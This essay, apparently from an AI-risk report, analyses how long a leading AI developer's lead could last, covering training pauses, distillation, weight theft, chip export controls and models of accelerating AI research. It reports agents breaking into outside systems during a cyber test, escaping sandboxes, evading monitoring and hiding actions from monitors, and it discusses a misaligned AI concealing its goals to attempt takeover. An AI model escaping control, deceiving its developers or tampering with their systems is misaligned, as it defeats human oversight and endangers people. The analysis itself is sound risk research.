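A developer that withholds a finished model hides its lead and can keep using the model for its own research. If it instead pauses training for two weeks while its rivals continue, a four-month lead shrinks to three and a half months.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused again after the escape of 20 September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier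 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two pauses add up to 25 days. That is only a rough measure of how much they shortened OpenAI's lead, because smaller training runs continued after the first pause while the largest run waited longer than two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, which would have offset part of OpenAI's loss relative to Anthropic but not relative to other developers.

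The pauses also limited how much OpenAI could gain from models it was withholding, because a model that researchers can't use doesn't speed up research. In August it stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and in September it stopped its most capable models from using tools, even for its own staff.

New safeguards can slow a developer after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. If that applied to all its research, and research speed were proportional to computing power, OpenAI would do ten months' work in a year and lose two months a year to a rival without such monitoring. The real loss is smaller because only part of the work needs the extra computing.

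Developers know that pausing alone puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted independent evaluators to have much the same access as a developer's own staff, developers to adopt shared safety standards, and countries to coordinate how fast AI advances. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, but new models kept coming out in early October.

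If every developer stopped for the same two months, their order and time leads would not change. If everyone instead halved their pace, the gap in ability would stay the same but the follower would take twice as long to close it, so a four-month lead would become eight months. If everyone agreed not to go beyond a fixed level of ability, followers could keep improving until they reached it, and the lead would disappear. A pause by American developers alone would preserve the order among them but shorten their lead over Chinese developers. That lead was about six months in spring 2026, so a three-month pause would halve it.

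A joint pause also requires developers to know what the others are doing. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that paused when OpenAI did and waited for its announcement to resume would have lost three weeks. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could shorten that delay.

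Pauses are least likely to reduce the lead of a misaligned AI that hides its goals well, which is the kind that matters most here. OpenAI stopped training because it saw its agents misbehave. An AI like this would give its developer no such warning, so it would probably keep its full lead. Its lead might even grow if a more visibly misaligned rival caused another developer to stop.

### Other models inside the leading developer

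The AI closest in ability to a misaligned leader may well belong to the same developer. OpenAI announced a significantly more capable model about a month after it first reported evaluating Astra, while the leading developers' releases are up to about four months apart. Developers also keep several versions of each model. Anthropic saved snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the internal model. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

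Whether a developer's other models would be rivals to its leading model depends on their goals. Under Carlsmith's rule, AIs count as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcomes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single model with different safeguards, so they would probably count as one. An earlier snapshot shares the leader's lineage, but later training may have changed the leader's goals. A successor would count as the same agent only if the leader had passed on its goals. If humans trained the successor towards other goals, it could be the leader's most dangerous opponent, because it would soon be stronger than the leader and might replace it.

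Successive models from one developer can behave quite differently. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a very hard cyber task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests designed to resemble the July incident, while Astra never did. The later GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than Astra. But the order depends on the test, since AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These results suggest that a shared developer doesn't guarantee shared goals, although two AIs that behave differently in tests could still want the same thing.

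Developers already use their models to monitor one another. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after the research model began getting around its restrictions. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

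The main weakness of these in-house opponents is that the leader may be able to reach them. Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview focuses on this kind of threat, where a model tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation running it. When OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI also encrypts saved versions of Astra-class models, which would make them harder for another model to steal.

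A stored model can't resist anyone until a person or another AI starts it and gives it chips. A predecessor already running on other companies' servers is better able to resist, because the leader would have to attack those servers as well. In-house models therefore count as near-peers only if they have different goals, are already running and are out of the leader's reach. A developer's released predecessor is more likely to meet all three conditions than its snapshots or its successor in training, even though the successor may be closer to the leader in ability.

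## How followers catch up, and what slows them

A follower can learn the leader's methods, train on its models' outputs, steal the models, or get enough chips to do the same research itself. Whether today's gaps last until takeoff will depend largely on how well each of these works.

### Copying ideas

Methods spread from a leading developer when researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct a technique from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also notes that once one developer has shown that something can be done, others know it is worth the effort, and compares this to the four-minute mile.

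The best-documented case is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek copied the method about four months later, releasing R1 in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored open and closed models on the tests that were hard at the time, setting the best result on each test to 100. The best open model started 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap and matched o1-preview in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out, but by then OpenAI had released o3 and was still ahead.

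A developer with more resources may copy faster. A writer for Epoch AI had heard a rumour, which he found believable, that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag would have been longer.

Copying a model can also take less computing than making the original. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, while its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. A small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's copy scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much computing.

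Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers are getting faster, with the catch-up time halving in each generation of models. In the current generation, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, an open model passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 came out only weeks later and did better on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a much weaker trend than halving. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

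Catching up can be measured more generally by how quickly the computing needed for a given ability falls. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown what works. An unusually high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It grouped models by ability and fitted a trend to the computing that successive models in each group had needed. The median trend was a 16-fold fall each year, or a halving every 2.9 months. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

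Other estimates of the rate are far lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, which put the yearly fall at about 2.8-fold (a halving every eight months), threefold and fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several-fold to ten-fold or more, and changing some statistical assumptions can move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

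MIRI's figure may be too high. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that contamination and tuning for benchmarks probably inflate later models' scores more. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, so they may need less training compute because they use more compute for each answer. The author replied that new training methods are what algorithmic progress consists of. He also thought that some inefficiently trained models in the data, such as xAI's Grok, would bias the estimate downwards, and noted that groups without such models showed steep falls too.

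The disagreement matters because it changes how long a shortage of chips can hold a follower back. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing as the follower, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can afford to train a model like the leader's present one after

t = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g months.

| Yearly fall in computing needed (g) | Leader has 3 times the computing | Leader has 10 times the computing |
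|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

The formula keeps the follower's computing fixed. If that computing also tripled every year, a 16-fold fall would act like a 48-fold one, and a tenfold shortage would delay the follower by about seven months. That is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models, which suggests that catch-up progress is faster than three- or fourfold a year. The match doesn't prove this, because the tripling is an assumption and nobody knows the real shortage precisely. Epoch AI suspects that much of the fall comes from better training data. Some of that data comes from the leaders' own models.

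Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. The leaders also get ideas from open developers, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

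### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to train its student on the text alone.

1. The follower gathers prompts in the areas where it wants to improve. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), puts a typical set at around a million prompts and says that finding good ones is often the hardest part.

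2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Developers usually hide or summarise that reasoning, because it is the most useful part to train on.

3. It filters the answers. One common method generates several answers to each prompt and keeps only those that pass a check.

4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it gives the student a first version of the skill.

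5. It improves the student by reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker scoring the student's attempts at many tasks.

Lambert, who has helped build open models, describes supervised fine-tuning as the start of a long process, and thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final result. In reinforcement learning, a student model learns best from its own attempts, which the teacher model can't supply. The teacher could grade those attempts, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way, but Lambert considers such grading messy and too expensive with the strongest models.

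Distillation can still give a quick gain in an area where the student is weak. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On the harder MATH test, the student scored 11 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on worked solutions. A very small student may have little capacity for harder mathematics, however good its teacher is.

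A distilled model's performance depends heavily on its size. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Distilled models are also often weaker at recalling facts. A follower with too few chips to train a large model can't make up for the shortage by copying a large model's answers.

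Distillation needs only a modest number of answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude by early 2026. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Lambert puts the total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he says could meaningfully improve a model. But he warns that data from a good teacher sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

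*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a controlled study by Apple researchers, found that a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert thinks this also happened at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Filtering helps explain how this happens, since a student trained only on a teacher's best attempts can learn to be right more often than the teacher usually is. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. A follower that uses distillation can therefore still overtake the leader, although Lambert thinks a Chinese developer is unlikely to overtake the American leaders this way.

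Nobody has published a controlled measurement of how many months distillation saves. The experiments compare test scores for small models over a short period. Estimating the time saved would require two developers with the same staff and chips, only one of which could query the leader's model. Lambert doubts the effect will be easy to measure as a time gap. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

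Epoch AI comes closest to a usable number, tentatively estimating from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly thanks to distillation. Under the formula above, a threefold reduction would be worth three months if the computing needed falls 60-fold a year, five months if it falls 16-fold, and a year if it falls threefold. These figures are generous, because the yearly fall probably already includes some of the gains from distillation.

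People at two companies with an interest in the question disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic, which sells the models being copied, wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. A researcher at Zyphra, a smaller developer that also trains on other models' outputs, argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data gives reinforcement learning a starting point, but the large gains come afterwards, from well-designed practice tasks and reliable checkers. He argued that Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper, and that if American models became unavailable, they could hire experts in China to write the starting data, as American developers already pay people to do.

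His best evidence is that DeepSeek also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had seen no worked examples from a teacher. The result was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. This shows that distillation isn't necessary, but not how much time a developer would lose without it. An extra month or two on every model would be enough to widen a lead.

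His claim that reinforcement learning gains nothing from other models may also be going out of date. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model while it worked on long tasks. Training then scored the student's own attempts, using what it had achieved with that help as a reference. Tested without the stronger model, the student scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 when trained simply to imitate the advised answers and 52.1 when trained only on its own unaided successes. The method needed no access to the stronger model's inner workings. The students were small, though, with one of about 9 billion parameters, and the gain may shrink for frontier models that already do well on such tasks.

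Developers can make distillation harder, mostly by hiding their models' reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of defences, such as altering the wording of answers. Of 27 combinations of defence and test, only removing the reasoning did substantial damage on mathematics, where it cut the student model's performance to 46 per cent of what it would have been. In every other combination the figure was at least 93 per cent. The teacher and student models both came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the simulated attacker didn't adapt, so the results don't show how the same defences would do against a determined company. They do suggest that a developer can't stop distillation by slightly degrading its answers, and would have to withhold something customers may want.

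### Stolen weights

A follower that stole the weights (the parameters) of the leader's best model would match the leader as soon as it could run the model, with no need for prompts, filtering or training. The theft could cut a lead from many months to days. The AI 2027 scenario includes such a theft.

The thief would get one model, but not necessarily the methods or data behind it. If the leader finished a better model four months later, the thief would be four months behind again, unless it had used the stolen model to speed up its own research. It would also need enough chips to run the model at scale.

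It is hard for outsiders to judge how likely such a theft is. Developers store their models on many machines, often on other companies' servers. They have to defend all of these against well-funded attackers, including governments, and, as the escapes at OpenAI showed, against their own agents. A leader therefore can't be sure that its weights are safe, though a follower can't count on stealing them when it needs them. Legal controls do little to prevent theft. The US government removed its export control on the weights of the most advanced models in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, but that control had regulated only lawful transfers.

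Theft would also help less against a misaligned AI than in an ordinary race between companies. The stolen model is a copy of the leader, and under Carlsmith's rule the two would count as one agent, so a thief who ran the model unchanged would add to the leader's side. The copy becomes a rival only if the thief changes its goals, and the thief might not know they need changing. A model the follower built itself is a more useful opponent, even if it is weaker.

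### Computing power

Chips affect every other way of catching up. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of the computing power they pay for on experiments, many of which need to be large because a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. A developer with few chips tests fewer ideas, trains smaller models and can make less use of distilled data.

Developers' chip counts are mostly not public, so Epoch AI compares spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI concludes that better methods, copied ideas and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. It says a major new method could change this, and stresses that the evidence is limited.

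Spending totals may exaggerate how short of computing any single model is, because a small developer can put much of its computing into one training run. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training computing between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It guesses that the gap in total computing has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in ability has too. Training computing is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. For example, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably used their computing inefficiently.

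Chinese developers can't easily buy the computing power to catch up, because US export controls keep the best American chips out of China and Chinese alternatives are much slower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do between 35 and 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. At those speeds, Huawei would need to make roughly 17 to 25 chips to match each Nvidia chip. Running that many chips would also take more power, and it is difficult to make them work together. Rubin's memory is also about five times as fast.

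Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries, smuggled them, or used American models to generate training data, a method called distillation. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing, because the American developer supplies the chips that generate the data. Getting around a ban on using a model is also much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit large-scale distillation, because it requires advanced chips. That is true of training on the data, but generating the data uses the American developer's chips.

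The chip shortage slows some followers more than others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have enough chips for frontier training runs, so if a new method leaks from one of them, the others may need nothing else to catch up, and the lead could disappear in months. A developer with a tenth of the computing has to find more chips or wait until the method needs less computing. If these conditions last until takeoff, the leader's nearest rivals are more likely to be other developers with plenty of chips than developers that depend on copying.

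That could change within a few years. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but was much less sure about the longer term, when Chinese chipmakers may have caught up. It also said American data centres were growing quickly enough to widen the gap. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said the gap may already be widening.

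### The restrictions of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, Chinese developers lost some of their access to both American models and American chips. Because the restrictions came so close together, separating their effects takes some care.

In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for five of them:

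| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 0.4 million |

These exchanges add up to about 190 million, four-fifths of them from Alibaba. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of such different lengths. DeepSeek averaged nearly 900,000 exchanges a day, about half of Alibaba's average. Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, as Exame reported in *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

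The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much training data the companies got, or how much it improved their models. Many of Z.ai's exchanges cleaned up reasoning that it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers. Alibaba, Z.ai and others also used Claude to help with their AI research, which is ordinary use, not distillation. Anthropic says that in its own experiments a student model made significant gains from fewer exchanges than these, but it didn't publish the size of the gains.

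Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace a model's ability to its source. In July Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The company had an obvious reason to say so. According to Anthropic's figures, Moonshot collected Claude's answers from May to July. But Kimi K3 came out in July, so the last of those answers would have arrived too late to affect it much. Lambert similarly thinks that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Moonshot could have trained on answers from older Claude models and still owe most of the improvement to its own work.

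Anthropic spent the year making distillation harder. It blocked accounts and required some users to prove their identity. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic added a safeguard against a common way of extracting the full reasoning. These measures had some effect. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's skills in cyber operations before releasing GLM-5.3, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

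The new restriction on chips took effect on 19 November. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre that will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with exceptions for some American companies.

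The threshold is low for a frontier developer, at about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips with that much combined computing power, running at 30 per cent of their peak, would take nearly seven months to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025.

The rule still allows access under licence. The Commerce Department will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. A data centre with chips already abroad also needs authorisation if it later starts using them for customers the rule covers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). How much computing Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences the government grants and how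 well it enforces the rule, and neither was clear by the end of November.

Reuters' sources described the first effects in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

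The delay to GLM-5.5 is the best evidence that blocking distillation slows a follower. Z.ai missed its November date before the chip rule could have had much effect, because existing arrangements could continue for 90 days. Tom's Hardware attributed Z.ai's later schedule to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source attributed the delay so far partly to safeguards against distillation, and only the further delay to chips. One source also said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot.

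This is weak evidence for a large effect. The sources were anonymous, and the delay had so far lasted only weeks. GLM-5.5 is also very large, with about 3 trillion parameters against 750 billion for the model it would replace, and large models are often delayed for other reasons. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Followers can also switch to distilling from another company's models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Safeguards at one company therefore do little if another company offers a model that is nearly as good with weaker protection. The measured gaps between the best American models are small, so an American developer that wants to stop distillation needs its rivals to protect their models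 too.

Moonshot's expected delay is evidence about chips, but it is a forecast that assumes the company loses all its overseas computing, which a licensing rule may not cause. The source said that computing available in China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot was already looking for alternatives, including data centres in Europe and chips from Chinese manufacturers. However, *The Information* reported that it had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

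If the forecast is right, losing chips would slow Moonshot far more than safeguards have slowed Z.ai so far. Releasing models less often widens a follower's gap even when each new model is as close to the leader as the last. Suppose each of a follower's models is six months behind on the day it comes out and the leader improves steadily. With a new model every six months, the follower is 12 months behind just before each release and nine months behind on average. With a new model every 12 months, it is 18 months behind just before each release and 12 months behind on average. The gap in the second case would be wider still if the later models were also developed with less computing power.

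Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap between Chinese and American models might grow to about nine months, from between three and six. It gave the hiding of models' reasoning as one cause, and *The Information* reported that this was also a problem for DeepSeek. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 that month and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap of 18 points was up from 12 in October. But the leading model had changed because Anthropic had released a new one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the chip rule took effect. The wider gap therefore reflects American progress more than it reflects either restriction. The next full generation of Chinese models, in 2027, would be a fair test of the restrictions.

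### Models that followers can't query

Keeping a model private protects it from distillation more thoroughly than safeguards do, because rivals can't copy answers they never see. Anthropic has detected campaigns to distil its public models almost continuously, but it has observed no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. It might have missed an attempt, but that is less likely when a company gives a model only to a few known partners, because it has far fewer accounts to watch.

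Followers act quickly once a model is released. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Distillation therefore starts on the release date, however long the developer has had the model. If a developer first uses a model internally for 15 weeks, its rivals start training on the model's outputs 15 weeks later than they could have, and if the developer never releases it, they can't start at all.

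Delayed or limited American releases may not end Chinese distillation while developers keep releasing other good models, though Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes people confidently predicting that they will. Lambert notes that frontier developers use internal models to generate training data for their public ones. A follower that distils the public model may therefore indirectly pick up some of the internal model's ability. It can also learn from the internal model's published results, or hire people who worked on it. Lambert also thinks that no leading developer will stop selling access altogether, because customers expect it and rivals would take the business.

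Commercial pressure to release models may weaken when it matters most for a takeover. A developer whose internal model greatly speeds up its own research has a reason to spend its chips on that research instead of on customers. Epoch AI lists withheld models among the limits on what followers can gain from distillation. Rivals with plenty of chips could still make progress independently, but those that had relied on the leader's outputs could learn only from its older, weaker models, which would be falling further behind its best.

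## What accelerating AI research does to a lead

A lead in ideas can grow while the lead in months stays the same. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two cars on a motorway ramp. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* also uses a toy model to explain how a lead in months can shrink.

In the model, several projects search for ideas. A project that finds one can share it with everyone or hoard it, in which case rivals have to rediscover it. Each project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

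If every project hoards everything, the leader finds new ideas faster because it starts with more, but its time lead doesn't change.

Kokotajlo then considers a leader that makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public work that rivals can use too. He compares this to a strong wind that supplies nine-tenths of the front car's acceleration and pushes the car behind just as hard. The lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

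Suppose the leader has 1,100 ideas, the follower has 1,000, and each gains 100 a year, so the follower is a year behind. Then research speeds up tenfold. Over the next year, both gain 900 public ideas, while the leader finds 100 private ideas and the follower finds 90. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 110, but the follower now gains 990 a year, so it is about six weeks behind.

A leader's time lead therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo thought a single company might do 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of takeoff, even if takeoff lasted several years. That share could rise much higher if the leader's AIs did most of its research, because their discoveries would stay on the company's servers unless someone leaked or published them.

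Leaks may also become less useful to followers. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that spying and leaking would not speed up as much as the technology, because they depend on people. If an idea takes six months to reach a rival through gossip and departing staff, a leader whose research has become ten times faster will by then have done five years' worth of research at the old pace. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was not sure it would outweigh the tendency of leads measured in time to shrink.

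### What a time lead is worth

A follower that is L months behind on the same path is as capable as the leader was L months ago. The capability lead is whatever the leader has gained since then, so a time lead of L months gives a larger capability lead when the leader is improving faster.

Let A be the quality of a developer's AI software, measured by how much research its AIs can do on a fixed number of chips. If A grows at a constant rate g, the leader's software is better than the follower's by a factor of

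exp(gL)

and this factor doesn't change over time. If A grows tenfold a year, for example, a lead of one month is worth a factor of 1.2, four months a factor of 2.2 and nine months a factor of 5.6.

If AIs do the research, better AIs do it faster, so growth can accelerate. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = c × A^(1+k)

where c sets the overall speed and k the strength of the feedback. When k is zero, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. When k is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, until on some date T the equation gives an infinite A. Before then, on date t,

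A = [k × c × (T − t)]^(−1/k)

The follower's A is the same expression with t − L in place of t. Dividing the leader's A by the follower's gives the capability lead as a factor of

[(T − t + L) ÷ (T − t)]^(1/k)

| Time lead (L) | Feedback (k) | 12 months before T | 3 months before T | 1 month before T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5 |
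| 4 months | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 25 |
| 9 months | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 months | 0.5 | 3.1 | 16 | 100 |

A four-month lead is worth less than a factor of two a year before T, but a month before T it is worth a factor of 5 with the stronger feedback and 25 with the weaker. Weaker feedback gives a larger gap because the leader's growth rate is 1 ÷ [k × (T − t)], so with a smaller k the leader must already be growing faster to reach T on the same date. The size of the gap depends on how fast the leader has recently been growing. Even with no acceleration, a leader whose software doubled every month would be 16 times ahead of a follower four months behind.

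The formula must fail before T, because no AI can become infinitely capable. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress on fixed chips must eventually slow, because signals take time to travel through the hardware and only a finite number of algorithms can run on it. As the leader approaches that limit, the follower keeps improving and the factor falls back towards one. A follower four months behind on the same path would reach the limit four months after the leader. The leader's largest advantage is temporary, but it might last long enough for a takeover attempt.

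The limit could be far above human ability. Eth and Davidson note that humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that being first is no reason to think they are near the maximum. They also estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations between birth and adulthood. When Eth and Davidson wrote, developers were already using close to 10²⁶ calculations to train an AI. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth as many.

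The formula also assumes that both developers have the same number of chips. If research speed is proportional to chips, a follower with m times as many chips moves along the curve m times as fast. It would need T − t + L months to reach T at the leader's speed, but only (T − t + L) ÷ m months at its own. It gets there first if

m > (T − t + L) ÷ (T − t)

Extra chips help a follower most early in takeoff. To reach T at the same time as the leader, a follower four months behind needs 1.3 times the leader's chips if the leader is a year from T, 2.3 times if it is three months away, and five times if it is one month away. With 50 per cent more chips than the leader, the follower would overtake a leader that was a year from T, reaching T in 10.7 months instead of 12. If the leader were three months from T, the follower would need 4.7 months and would lose.

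A shortage of chips lengthens a follower's lag instead. If the leader is a year from T, a follower four months behind with half as many chips would take 32 months to get there, so its lag would grow to 20 months. Accelerating research can preserve the time lead between two developers with similar chips while greatly lengthening the leader's lead over one with fewer. In practice, doubling chips probably less than doubles research speed, which would weaken both effects.

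### Estimates of the feedback

In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips, and AI progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson ask whether this would happen once AIs could do all the work of AI research. With better software, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling of software quality takes more research than the last.

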